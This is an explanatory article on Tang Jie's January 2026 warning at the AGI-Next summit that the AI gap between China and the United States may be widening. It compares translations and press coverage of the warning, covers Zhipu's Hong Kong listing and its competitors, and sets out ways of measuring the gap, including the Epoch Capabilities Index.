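# Tang Jie's January 2026 warning that the AI gap between China and the United States may be widening

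## Tang Jie, Zhipu and the week of the Hong Kong listing

On 10 January 2026 the computer scientist Tang Jie told a conference in Beijing that the gap between Chinese and American artificial intelligence might be widening. Tang is a professor at Tsinghua University and the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which had listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange two days earlier. Zhipu develops large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. Chinese companies had spent the previous year releasing models that anyone could download, and some of the best were Zhipu's. Tang doubted the view, by then common among observers, that China had nearly caught up with the United States.

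### From academic search to large language models

Tang earned his doctorate at Tsinghua in 2006 and stayed on. He worked in data mining, which means finding hidden patterns in large collections of data, and built AMiner, a search system for academic papers and the people who write them. According to a 2026 profile in the Greek newspaper To Vima, his laboratory had a national reputation by the 2010s and was known as a demanding place to work. A former member recalled colleagues staying until three in the morning to finish their experiments.

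In 2018 the Chinese government allowed researchers at state universities to start companies. Tang spun Zhipu out of his laboratory the next year, financing it in part through a data-analytics platform whose clients included Google and IBM. The laboratory was then doing well internationally in graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, which both deal with data as links between things. Tang told the Beijing conference that his group stopped work on both in 2019 and moved everyone to large models. When the American company OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Zhipu set out to build a model as good. It launched its own training framework, GLM, in 2021 and released GLM-130B, its first model on the scale of 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), in 2022. On his university homepage, Tang gives his aim as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as "teaching machines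 to think like humans".

Tang does not run Zhipu from day to day. The directors named in its stock-exchange announcement of 4 February 2026 include the chairman, Liu Debing, and the chief executive, Zhang Peng, but not Tang. Before the listing, however, he belonged to a group of five people and three investment vehicles that voted together and held about 33 per cent of the shares, according to Zhipu's draft listing document.

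### The listing

Zhipu's shares began trading on 8 January 2026. The company sold about 37.4 million new shares at HK$116.20 each and raised HK$4.35 billion, which The Star's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* (2026) converted to US$558 million. Some later accounts give HK$5.0 billion because they include extra shares that the underwriting banks took up in February under an option in the offer. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu, called the listing the first anywhere by a developer of large AI models.

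Zhipu's shares opened about 3 per cent up on their first day of trading and recovered from an early dip below the offer price, according to Caixin's *China’s Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). They then climbed to HK$131.5, about 13 per cent above the offer price, and Wang (2026), in *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut*, put the company's market value at about HK$57.9 billion. MiniMax, a rival developer from Shanghai, listed the following day and raised about US$620 million.

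Both companies' losses were growing. Zhipu had revenue of RMB312 million in 2024 and lost RMB2.96 billion. It spent RMB2.2 billion on research and development, seven times its revenue. In the first half of 2025 it lost another RMB2.36 billion. Part of each loss is an accounting charge on instruments that early investors held. Excluding that charge and staff share awards, Zhipu still lost RMB2.47 billion in 2024. Its net loss for all of 2025, without these exclusions, was RMB4.72 billion. Investors did not have that number in January, because the company did not publish Zhipu AI's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* until March.

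Zhipu gives away its main models, so its income comes from services around them. In 2024 about 85 per cent of revenue came from installing and adapting models on customers' own machines, and most of the rest came from selling access over the internet. This income could not cover the company's research costs, and Zhipu planned to spend about 70 per cent of the money raised in the listing on developing general-purpose models. Jenny Xiao, a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital, told CNN that Chinese AI companies were hurrying to list because they were "burning a lot of cash" and the public market was the easiest place to raise more.

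### The AGI-Next summit

Tang spoke at AGI-Next, a one-day conference on frontier AI. Tsinghua and Zhipu hosted it and Tang convened it, according to *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), an abridged English translation of the proceedings by the newsletter ChinaTalk. A Reuters report in Gulf Daily News identifies the host at Tsinghua as the Beijing Key Laboratory of Foundational Models.

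The other speakers came from Zhipu's direct competitors. Yang Zhilin, who had studied under Tang, runs Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. Lin Junyang (also called Justin Lin) was the technical lead for Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Yao Shunyu, who had recently left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent, joined by video link. Tang, Lin and Yao then sat on a panel with Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and the veteran computer scientist Zhang Bo closed the day.

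DeepSeek, the most famous Chinese laboratory, was absent. The Chinese technology account that published the transcript wrote that DeepSeek could not attend "for reasons everyone knows". ChinaTalk's translators took this to mean that its staff were busy finishing a new model.

Tang was speaking at his own event, to an audience of peers, two days after his company went public, and he was not answering an interviewer's question. A founder who has just listed his company has an obvious reason to praise Chinese models, which makes his warning somewhat more credible. But a company that spends seven times its revenue on research can also benefit when investors and officials believe China needs to catch up. On the same day, Tang said the government could help by giving risk-takers more time to innovate.

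American export controls were in the background of much of the discussion. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, explained in its report on the listings that US rules bar the chip designer Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips in China and restrict sales of the precision equipment needed to make them. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department also put Zhipu and nine subsidiaries on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them goods, software or technology covered by US export law. Zhipu told prospective investors that it had not relied on any such items and that the measure had not materially harmed its business.

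### Open-weight, closed and unreleased models

Tang's warning depends on a difference in how companies release their models. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The press often calls such models "open source", as did the speakers at AGI-Next. A university or a competitor can, for example, copy Zhipu's GLM-4.5, run it on its own machines and alter it without asking permission.

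A closed model is one that the public can use through its developer's service but cannot download. OpenAI's GPT models, which power ChatGPT, work this way. Users send questions to the company's computers, which return answers, and the model's parameters stay on those computers.

An unreleased model is one that its developer uses internally or shares only with selected organisations, so outsiders cannot freely test it. Lin hinted at one at the summit, saying that Alibaba had extended the amount of text its Qwen models could take in at once to more than a million tokens (words or pieces of words), but that "internally" the figure had already reached several million.

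Researchers compare models mainly by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Lin discussed one called SWE-bench, which gives a model a reported bug in a real software project and checks whether the model's code change fixes it. In July 2025 his team thought scores of 67 and 69 were rather good. By January, he said, scores above 75 were appearing.

### What Chinese laboratories had released by January 2026

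The run of releases began in January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, a powerful open-weight model that it said had cost far less to build than its American equivalents. US share prices briefly fell, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model impressive. Investors in Moonshot phoned Yang to ask why he had not anticipated it.

DeepSeek had also published its methods, and competitors used them. One was the "mixture of experts" design, which saves computing power by sending each piece of work to a few specialised parts of the model and leaving the rest idle. Another, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a conversation by storing a compressed version of the earlier text. Moonshot used mixture of experts and a variant of multi-head latent attention in Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. DeepSeek in turn adopted a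 training technique that Moonshot had refined. Yang told the summit that K2 could take 200 to 300 steps in a row with software tools and had beaten OpenAI on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions.

Alibaba's main release of the year was Qwen3, a family of models covering 119 languages and dialects. The company had published open-weight models in many sizes since August 2023. Lin recalled that Alibaba released the smallest of the early models because a junior colleague pointed out that students without much computing power needed something they could run if they were to graduate on time.

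Zhipu released GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters, on 28 July 2025. The company built it to combine reasoning, programming and work as an agent, which means using tools to carry out a task over many steps. GLM-4.6 followed in September, and GLM-4.7 was already out when Zhipu's shares began trading (Zhitong Finance, 2026). Tang described the Chinese developers as chasing one another and taking turns in the lead. On the day Zhipu released GLM-4.5, he said, "we were in front".

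The test results that Zhipu showed to investors help explain why people thought the race was nearly level. On a set of twelve benchmarks in July 2025, GLM-4.5 scored 63.2, while the best competing model in the world scored 65.0 and the weakest in the comparison 46.3. GLM-4.5 came third overall and first among open-weight models. The gap to the leader was somewhat larger in individual categories, at 3.0 points on agent tasks, 4.6 on coding and 5.4 on reasoning. The results also call for some caution because Zhipu ran the comparison itself and used it to sell shares. Tang gave another reason for caution. After the release, users asked GLM-4.5 to write a complete version of the video game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single request, and it produced a program full of bugs. Zhipu had to collect many realistic programming environments and train the model further in them, rewarding it when its code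 demonstrably worked.

Chinese models were also gaining users. Liu reports in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, a CNN analysis, that in September 2025 Qwen overtook Llama, the American company Meta's open-weight family, as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main public library of such models. Liu also cites a study by OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many companies' models, which found that Chinese open-weight models' share of worldwide use rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30 per cent in 2025. American firms such as Airbnb had adopted Qwen for customer service. In his New Year address President Xi Jinping spoke of Chinese AI models "racing ahead", and the two Hong Kong listings a week later seemed to support his claim.

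Downloads and usage are weaker evidence of technical parity than they seem. People choose a free model partly because it is free, and Chinese companies had commercial reasons to give theirs away. Alibaba could use them to win cloud customers, and start-ups could attract developers quickly. Xiao told CNN that Chinese consumers and businesses do not pay for software, so there was "no other choice". The leading American companies mostly kept their best models closed, so Chinese developers had little competition among models that could be downloaded. Liu reported that the closed models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were still ahead on overall benchmark performance.

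## What Tang Jie said, and how firmly he said it

Tang gave his warning a little past the middle of a keynote called "Let Machines Think Like Humans", between reviewing the models Zhipu released in 2025 and discussing what should come next. The warning takes up only four sentences in ChinaTalk's translation, which has the fullest English text of the passage.

### The passage sentence by sentence

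Tang started with the mood in the Chinese industry, saying that some people might feel excited after the recent open releases and think that Chinese models "seem to have surpassed America's".

Tang then warned, "The real answer is probably that our gap might still be widening," because most American large models were still closed. He criticized himself and his colleagues for "playing in open source to make ourselves feel good" while the gap "hasn't narrowed the way we imagined". He ended by saying that China might be doing pretty well in some areas but still had to acknowledge the challenges and gaps it faced.

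Tang was confident that people overrated China's progress, but much less sure that the gap was widening. He used both "probably" and "might" when he said it was. He did not hedge his claim that the gap had failed to narrow as people imagined, but that claim is much weaker, because it could be true even if the gap had shrunk. If people believed that China had gone from a year behind to one month behind, when it was really six months behind, the gap would have halved but still not narrowed as much as they imagined.

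Tang hedges often, so it is hard to know how much weight to put on his hedges here. In the same translation, he says that even his own company, Zhipu, will "probably keep scaling" in 2026. But he could also be emphatic, and on the panel later that day he said that a new paradigm (a new basic approach to building AI) would "definitely emerge" in 2026. My best reading is that he had more than a passing doubt and leaned towards thinking that the gap was widening, but wasn't certain and chose not to assert it.

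The word "still" implies that the gap had already been widening. None of the other English versions has it, so it may be the translators' choice.

### How the English versions differ

ChinaTalk includes the original Chinese for some of the speakers' phrases but not for this passage, so readers of English can best judge Tang's wording by comparing translations.

Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) has more of the keynote than ChinaTalk but a shorter form of the warning. Its text comes from Quantum Bit, a Chinese technology outlet that edited the speeches. The English is careless in places, for example expanding HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) as "Human-Level Evaluation". eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) draws on the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. MEXC's *Top China AI researchers say the tech gap with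 the U.S* (2026), an article reposted by a cryptocurrency exchange, draws on the Wall Street Journal.

Two more versions are looser. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* translates the panel and quotes one line of the keynote in its introduction. *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (Du, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, paraphrases the warning without quoting it.

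| Version | What Tang says about the gap | Reason he gives |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | It "might still be widening" | American models are mostly closed |
| Wallstreetcn | It "may not be narrowing and could even be widening" | None |
| eWeek | It "may in fact be widening" | The US has many models it has not released |
| MEXC | "The truth may be that the gap is actually widening" | None |
| Geopolitechs | It "may not have narrowed" | None |
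| Du (paraphrase) | China has not closed it and risks falling further behind | None |

In all of the first four versions, Tang thought the gap might be widening when he spoke, and each version includes a "may", "might" or "could". They come from several translators, so there is little doubt that he said something like this. The words "actually" and "in fact" contrast his view with the popular one without making it more certain, though a hurried reader could take "actually widening" as a flat assertion.

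Geopolitechs and Du change the claim itself. Geopolitechs says the gap has not narrowed, which could mean it has stayed the same. Du describes a risk of falling further behind, which concerns the future, so someone who read only Du's report would not learn that Tang thought the gap might already be widening.

The two versions differ less in the belief that Tang set out to correct. In ChinaTalk's translation, people think that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in general, while in Wallstreetcn's they think so only "in certain dimensions". The narrower belief is easier to defend and harder to refute by pointing to the overall gap.

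### "Closed" and "not released"

The versions also differ on Tang's reason, and that difference matters more than the one between "might" and "may". Outsiders can score a closed model's answers but cannot freely test an unreleased model, so a country's lead in unreleased models could grow without appearing in any public ranking.

ChinaTalk's translation supports "closed". Du also mentions closed American models, but as the models China is trailing, not as the reason for the warning. Only eWeek gives unreleased models as the reason, in a quotation from Tang. A translator may have taken "closed" to mean "kept from the public", or Tang may have used the word loosely enough to cover both. In the fuller transcript, which is the better guide to what he said, Tang does not mention unreleased models.

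eWeek adds that, according to Tang, benchmarks capture only what is publicly available, and that American companies probably have more advanced internal systems backed by far more compute and capital. Neither ChinaTalk nor Wallstreetcn has these remarks in the keynote. Both texts are edited, so he may have made them. But the point about compute closely resembles what Lin Junyang said on the panel, and eWeek may have run the two men's arguments together.

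Wallstreetcn's text may show what Tang meant by "closed". Just before the warning, he showed a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. He said almost all of the top five models marked in blue were Chinese, and he took this as a sign of China's influence in open models. The best American models would not appear in a ranking of open models, because they are closed. If this was his point, it explains why the ranking makes China look stronger than it is, but not why the gap would be growing, although ChinaTalk's "because" presents it as the reason for that growth.

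### What he left out

Tang gave no figure for the gap and did not say whether he meant benchmark scores, months of delay or something broader. He also did not say when the widening began, how fast it was happening or how long it would last, and he named no American company or model in the passage.

Earlier in the keynote, Tang had mentioned Zhipu's July 2025 comparison of GLM-4.5 with its competitors. That comparison would not have supported his warning much, because results from a single date cannot show whether a gap is growing or shrinking.

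He did not mention chips in the translated passage either. MEXC's article puts his words directly after a statement that the problem "comes down to computer chips", but that is the article's explanation. On the panel, Tang compared companies' and universities' stocks of AI chips. He said that a year or two earlier, a company might have had ten thousand and a university none or one. He thought the difference had since shrunk to perhaps tenfold.

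### The talk before the warning

Tang had spent the first part of the keynote on how models had improved, comparing their progress to a child's schooling. Around 2020 they answered simple questions, in the next two years they learned calculation and basic reasoning, and by 2023 and 2024 they could handle graduate-level problems. He recalled that in 2021 a programmer often had to generate ten programs to get one that ran, whereas models now often completed complex tasks at the first attempt.

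DeepSeek's success in early 2025 had convinced Zhipu that chat was nearly a solved problem and that further work on it would bring only small gains. The company debated whether to concentrate instead on reasoning, programming and agents, or on systems that research a subject and write long reports. It chose the first without wholly giving up the second.

After the *Plants vs. Zombies* complaints, Zhipu trained GLM-4.5 further using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A computer checks the results, so the model can train on a very large scale without people grading its attempts. But the method needs tasks with checkable answers, and Tang said these were running out. A computer can test whether code runs, but people still have to judge whether a web page looks good.

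Tang reported that GLM-4.7 had improved notably on GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, and that Zhipu had reached a relatively good overall score on Artificial Analysis by the end of 2025. He cautioned against reading too much into such results, saying that many models do very well on a particular benchmark without becoming more useful to users. Zhipu had therefore asked experienced engineers to judge its models on real programming tasks. Tang's doubts about scores give some support to his warning that the gap may be widening, because models with near-equal scores could still differ in usefulness. But his doubts do not show whether the scores overstate Chinese or American models more.

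In December, Zhipu released AutoGLM, a small open-weight model with nine billion parameters that operates a phone on the user's behalf. Training it on large amounts of agent data made it much better at this work, but Tang acknowledged that it might have lost some of its general language and reasoning ability.

### The programme for 2026

Directly after the warning Tang asked, "What should we do next?" He answered by listing abilities in which people still far exceed models.

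Tang wanted models that take in several kinds of information from the start, as people do when they combine what they see, hear and touch. He also wanted models to have memory and to learn continually, which means that they go on learning after their initial training. He described three levels of memory in a person (short-term, working and long-term) and a fourth that belongs to humanity as a whole, the knowledge that people have written down. He also wanted models to reflect on their own behaviour. He thought that they might one day become self-aware, and acknowledged that many of his colleagues disagreed.

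He expected Zhipu to continue scaling in 2026, which means improving models by adding data and compute. In Wallstreetcn's text, he calls this a good method but also a lazy one. He also wanted to spend effort on "scaling the unknown", meaning looking for approaches that nobody had yet defined.

New model architectures were a large part of the plan. Almost all current language models use a design called the transformer, which compares every part of a text with every other part. The work grows roughly with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. Tang wanted designs that could handle very long texts with less computation and compress knowledge into less space, and he hoped to build memory and continual learning on top of them. He said that with these abilities and better perception, models could carry out long tasks on phones and computers. He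 also thought that 2026 might be a breakthrough year for AI in scientific research.

Tang proposed a research agenda. He did not propose to catch up by obtaining more chips or by keeping Zhipu's models closed, which suggests he thought new ideas could do much to close the gap. The agenda was also his own company's, and a warning about complacency was a useful way to introduce it.

Tang returned to the limits of scaling during the panel. He said a developer might increase its training data from 10 terabytes to 30 and then to 100, but could spend one or two billion on the extra training and gain very little. (Geopolitechs gives the sum in dollars, while ChinaTalk names no currency.) He proposed measuring "intelligence efficiency", the improvement in a model for each unit of investment. Geopolitechs places this idea beside the warning in its introduction, but Tang raised it when answering a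 separate question about the next paradigm.

### His answer on the panel

At the end of the panel the moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that a Chinese team would be the world's leading AI company in three to five years, and what would have to happen first. Yao Shunyu thought the chances quite high, Lin put them at 20 per cent, and Tang gave no number.

He began by saying that there was "indeed a gap in research, especially in enterprise AI labs", in ChinaTalk's translation. Geopolitechs translates this as a gap in "foundational research" and doesn't mention company laboratories. In both versions he stated the gap without the hedges he had used in the keynote. He was now comparing the research behind the two countries' models rather than the models themselves, and he did not repeat that the gap might be widening.

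Tang then gave three grounds for hope. The first was that researchers born in the 1990s and 2000s were far better than earlier generations, and some were willing to take serious risks. He named Lin, Yao and the Kimi team as examples. He joked that his own generation was the unluckiest, because the older generation was still working when the world passed to the younger one.

His second reason was that conditions in China, including competition between large and small companies and the difficulties facing start-ups, might be improving. Lin had just complained that delivering products to customers used up most of his team's compute. Tang responded that talented people needed more time for real innovation.

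The last was persistence. Tang said conditions would never be ideal and researchers had to keep going anyway. If they did, "maybe the ones who make it to the end will be us", in ChinaTalk's translation. Geopolitechs translates this as "we may just end up winning", which sounds more like a forecast of victory.

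## How news outlets reported the warning

The Decoder, an online publication about AI, covered Tang's warning in one sentence of its article *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. According to the article, Tang warned that China might be falling further behind the United States, "though recent open-source releases suggest otherwise".

In his keynote, Tang had mentioned those releases to explain why some people wrongly thought China had overtaken the United States, but The Decoder's sentence makes them look like a reason to doubt him. Someone who read only this four-paragraph report might conclude that Tang had overlooked the releases, even though his own company had made several of them.

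### What an open release can show

The Decoder's clause can be read more charitably if "suggest" means "give the impression". It then only condenses Tang's own point, that the gap may be growing even though the releases make it look small. Other outlets made this point clearer. A report by the news agency AFP, carried by The Standard, said Tang gave his warning "despite" Chinese companies' achievements in open models, which made the concession part of the warning. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported his view that enthusiasm for these models can give a misleading picture of the race. The Decoder does not mention that Tang discussed the releases, so most readers will probably take the clause as the outlet's own evidence against him.

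The releases can reasonably be counted as some evidence of progress, since almost nobody would have needed Tang's warning if Chinese open-weight models had been poor. 3DTested's trade-press article *Qwen boss says Chinese AI models have 'less than 20%' chance* says, without giving scores, that Qwen, DeepSeek and others had closed much of the gap on standard benchmarks, particularly for Chinese-language and specialised tasks.

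A strong open release establishes a minimum level for China. Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes a model that scores 60 on some test. China's best model is then at least that good, and it may be better, because Chinese companies hold some work back too. Anyone can download the model and repeat the test, so this minimum is more trustworthy than a score that a developer reports for a model nobody else can run. (It can still be too high if the developer tuned the model for that test.)

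Measuring the distance to the best American model also requires that model's score, which can't be learned from the Chinese release. If the best American model that outsiders can test scores 65, China is at most five points behind it. But if an American company also has an unreleased model that would score 75, China could be fifteen points behind the United States.

Judging whether the gap is widening requires both countries' scores at two dates. If Chinese models rose from 50 to 60 in a year while the best American model rose from 54 to 68, the Chinese gains would be impressive, but the gap would still have doubled from four points to eight. The Decoder could therefore be right that the releases were impressive without having a good reason to reject Tang's warning. This shows only that the gap could widen despite the open releases, and Tang would need other evidence that it was widening.

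Journalists kept drawing the same inference after January. In July 2026 the German broadcaster DW called Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, "the latest sign of the gap closing". DW had a better argument than The Decoder, because it compared K3 with Claude Fable 5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, and found that the two were close on important benchmarks. To show that the gap had closed, DW would also need a similar comparison from an earlier date, and even that would cover only models the public can use.

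### Opposite headlines from one summit

Bloomberg and Reuters both covered AGI-Next, but their stories could easily have given readers opposite impressions. Bloomberg's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US*, by Liu and Huang, reported that some of the most prominent people in Chinese AI thought the country was unlikely to overtake the United States soon. The South African site TechCentral ran Laurie Chen's Reuters story as "China is closing in on US tech lead despite constraints". The version in the Arab newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, *China Is Closing in on US Technology Lead Despite Constraints* (2026), adds "AI Researchers Say" to the headline.

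None of the researchers quoted in the Reuters story says that China is closing in. Yao Shunyu comes closest, but his optimism is a forecast about the next few years. The headline is also stronger than the story's first sentence, where Reuters wrote only that China "can narrow" the gap.

Tang gave his warning in the keynote, but the Reuters story quotes only from the panel. It accurately reports that he praised young Chinese entrepreneurs for taking risks and said the government could help give them more time to innovate. It does not mention that he thought the gap might be widening, so a reader who knew him only from this story would count him among the optimists.

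Bloomberg's headline has a smaller problem. It uses the plural "leaders", but in ChinaTalk's transcript only Tang says that the gap between the two countries' models may be widening. Lin Junyang said the Americans had much more compute, but not that their advantage was growing, and Yao was fairly optimistic.

Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) goes further by also dropping Tang's "might" from its headline. The article says that officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu thought their industry lacked the resources to rival OpenAI and Anthropic, and that China had "only a slim chance" of catching up. But the Tencent official was Yao, who had just called the chance of a Chinese company leading the world quite high. Two articles that relay Bloomberg's reporting, Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) and the one in 3DTested, also say that Lin's peers at Tencent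 and Zhipu shared his view. Yao agreed with Lin that access to chips was a serious obstacle but disagreed about the odds.

The transcript contains support for either story. Yao's forecast and Tang's praise for younger researchers suggest that China is gaining, while Tang's keynote and Lin's forecast suggest that it is not. Reuters presented that week's successful stock-market listings of Zhipu and MiniMax as a sign of growing confidence, which suits a headline about closing in. Bloomberg put the billion dollars that the two companies had raised next to the warnings, and the contrast made the warnings more newsworthy.

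Other outlets emphasized different parts of the event. Du, writing for Caixin, led with the executives' view that chatbots were nearing their limits and first mentioned the gap at the end of the second paragraph. Du also credited the speakers as a group with the warning that the gap could grow. The Standard's *AI trend shifts from simple chat to intelligent agents* led with the industry's move towards models that can carry out work lasting several weeks.

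AFP cited Tang's warning in an article about whether Chinese AI companies could become profitable. It included his qualifier "may" and his point that American models are mostly closed, then discussed the companies' losses and the cost of computing under US sanctions.

CNN's analysis, by Liu, does the most to separate the popularity of AI models from their performance. It opens with Lin's forecast, adds Tang's warning, and then describes China's success with open models and industrial uses of AI, without presenting the open models' success as an answer to Tang.

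### What Lin and Yao forecast

The Decoder credits Yao with the view that China could realistically catch up in "three to five years", but that period came from the moderator, Li Guangmi, who had asked the panel about a Chinese team's chances of leading the world. Yao replied that the probability was "actually quite high" and that he was fairly optimistic. He was also talking about a Chinese company taking the lead, which is more than catching up, and Reuters reported both points correctly.

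Yao argued that China quickly replicates whatever others discover and often improves on it, as it had in manufacturing and electric vehicles. He thought it also had an advantage in electricity and infrastructure. But he said China might need a breakthrough in lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and its AI companies needed paying business customers, at home or abroad. Above all, he said, China needed more people willing to take risks on new ideas.

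The lithography condition could be hard to meet in time. Reuters reported that China had a working prototype of an advanced machine, but that the machine had not yet produced working chips and might not do so until 2030. That is near the end of the period Li had asked about. Earlier in the panel, when Li asked which company was most likely to lead if a new approach to AI emerged in 2027, Yao named OpenAI. His optimism seems to rest mainly on how well Chinese companies develop an idea once somebody has shown that it works.

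Lin called Li's question "dangerous", because people at such an event are not supposed to be negative about everything. He pointed out that American companies, unlike Alibaba, could put a huge amount of compute into research on the next generation of models. But he saw some advantages in having few chips. It forces companies to fit their algorithms closely to their hardware, and he thought they might one day design models and chips together.

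Alibaba had already missed one chance to do that. In 2021 its chip team asked Lin whether AI models would still use the transformer design in three years, which was how long a new chip would take. He answered that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. In 2026 he was still there and AI models still used the transformer, and he told the panel he regretted not pushing the chip team harder.

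Li then pressed him for a number. The accounts differ on what it was, and also on what it referred to.

| Account | Lin's figure | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 20% | The leading AI company being Chinese |
| Geopolitechs | 20% | A Chinese company leading globally |
| Wallstreetcn, transcript | About 20% | Innovation happening in China |
| Wallstreetcn, summary | No more than 20% | China leading the next paradigm |
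| The Decoder | Less than 20% | A Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Business Today, from Bloomberg | Less than 20% | A Chinese company leapfrogging them through fundamental breakthroughs |
| Liu, for CNN | "Below 20 percent" | A Chinese company overtaking the American leaders |

The difference between 20 per cent and slightly less hardly matters. In ChinaTalk's version, Lin then adds that 20 per cent is "already very optimistic", so "less than 20 per cent" is a fair paraphrase of his view. Liu quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent", followed by the same remark about optimism. ChinaTalk and Liu may have translated his answer differently.

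More importantly, the transcripts differ on what Lin's 20 per cent figure appears to describe. In ChinaTalk's transcript, Lin says that greater willingness to take risks might lead to innovation in China, and that the probability "isn't very large". Li then repeats the question about the leading company, and Lin answers 20 per cent. Wallstreetcn's transcript leaves out Li's follow-up, so the figure seems to describe the chance of innovation. A cut like this could explain why some reports mention breakthroughs or a new paradigm. But a company could also take the lead by steadily improving known methods, so a forecast about breakthroughs covers fewer ways for China to succeed.

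Wallstreetcn's summary attributes the low figure to "several core figures" and calls it part of an industry consensus, but Lin was the only panellist who gave a number. Yang Qiang, the only academic on the panel besides Tang, recalled that the internet began in America and China soon caught up. He expected Chinese companies to do well with consumers first and businesses later.

These forecasts are weak evidence of whether Tang was right, because China could gain on the United States without overtaking it. China could halve the gap by 2030 and still not have the leading company, which would justify Lin's pessimism even though the gap had narrowed. The gap could also widen during 2026 before a Chinese company later took the lead with a new method. Bloomberg's headline is about a widening gap, but its opening sentence is about China's chances of overtaking, so readers could easily take those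 chances as evidence that the gap is widening.

### Whether the speakers had a motive

Semafor reported that one unnamed China technology analyst suspected the speakers of lobbying Beijing to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The suspicion was reasonable because, according to eWeek, Washington had approved H200 sales to China in late 2025, but Beijing had reportedly urged some companies to pause their purchases and use domestic chips. Companies that wanted the H200 therefore had to persuade their own government, and a summit at Tsinghua was a good place to make their case by describing how far behind they were. Li closed the panel by calling for more capital and more compute for young researchers.

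The suspicion fits Lin and Yao better than Tang. They talked about compute and chipmaking, while Tang's warning, in the fullest translation, does not mention chips. He wanted the government to provide a better environment for people who take risks. Zhipu also had less to gain from a change of policy in Beijing, because it would still have been on the US Entity List. Liu later listed DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but not Zhipu, as companies that had reportedly received Beijing's conditional approval to buy H200s. Tang may have had other reasons to care what officials thought, since ChinaTalk describes Zhipu as focused on state customers.

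Zhipu's stock-market listing gave Tang a reason to sound confident, and its shares had already risen 36 per cent since their debut, according to Business Today. By June, he was publicly telling Elon Musk that China would have a model as good as Anthropic's best within the year, according to Shen (2026) in *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*.

Tang's motives affect how much weight his warning deserves. Suppose a reader thinks the gap is equally likely to be widening or not. If Tang wanted government help badly enough to give the warning in most circumstances, the probability of his giving it might be 80 per cent if the gap was widening and 60 per cent if it wasn't. The warning should then raise the reader's estimate that the gap is widening from 50 to only about 57 per cent. If the listing instead made him reluctant to speak, and the probabilities were 40 and 10 per cent, the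 estimate should rise to 80 per cent. These numbers are invented, and outsiders don't know the real ones. But the size of the gap doesn't depend on why Tang spoke, so evidence about the models themselves is more useful than guesses about his motives.

Tang had seen firsthand where Zhipu's models failed, so he was a good judge of whether people were overrating Chinese AI. But he had no obvious way of knowing what American companies had not released. Yao, who had recently worked at OpenAI, probably knew more about that than anyone else on the panel, and he was the one who thought a Chinese company had a good chance of taking the lead.

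## What "gap" and "widening" can mean

Tang did not say what he was measuring. The gap between two countries' models can grow on one measure while it holds steady or shrinks on another, so whether his warning is true may depend on the measure.

### Score gap and time lag

Suppose the best American model at time t scores F(t) on some test and the best Chinese model scores C(t). The score gap is F(t) − C(t), the number of points by which the Chinese model trails. The time lag L is how long ago the best American model first reached the Chinese model's current score, so C(t) = F(t − L). If China's best model scores 60 today and an American model first scored 60 seven months ago, the lag is seven months, whatever American models score now.

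In practice the American level rises in jumps, when a company releases a better model, so the equation often has no exact solution. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes the best Chinese score on each day and finds the last day on which the best American model was no better. It treats models within one point of each other as equal. Under this rule the lag grows by one day each day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it drops. A lag that has grown for two months may have done so only because Chinese companies are between releases.

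The two measures also widen under different conditions. The score gap grows whenever American models are improving faster than Chinese ones now. For the lag, differentiating C(t) = F(t − L) gives

dL/dt = 1 − C′(t) / F′(t − L),

where C′ and F′ are the rates of improvement. The lag therefore grows when Chinese models are improving more slowly than American models did at the same level, some months earlier. If American progress has sped up since then, China can match the old pace and lose points without losing any time.

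### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

To apply these formulas over several years, researchers need a scale that doesn't run out. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from about 40 benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability A and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D))).

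A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but going from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to fit the known scores. Models that took several tests link those tests to one another, so the index can compare two models that never took the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach with 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark.

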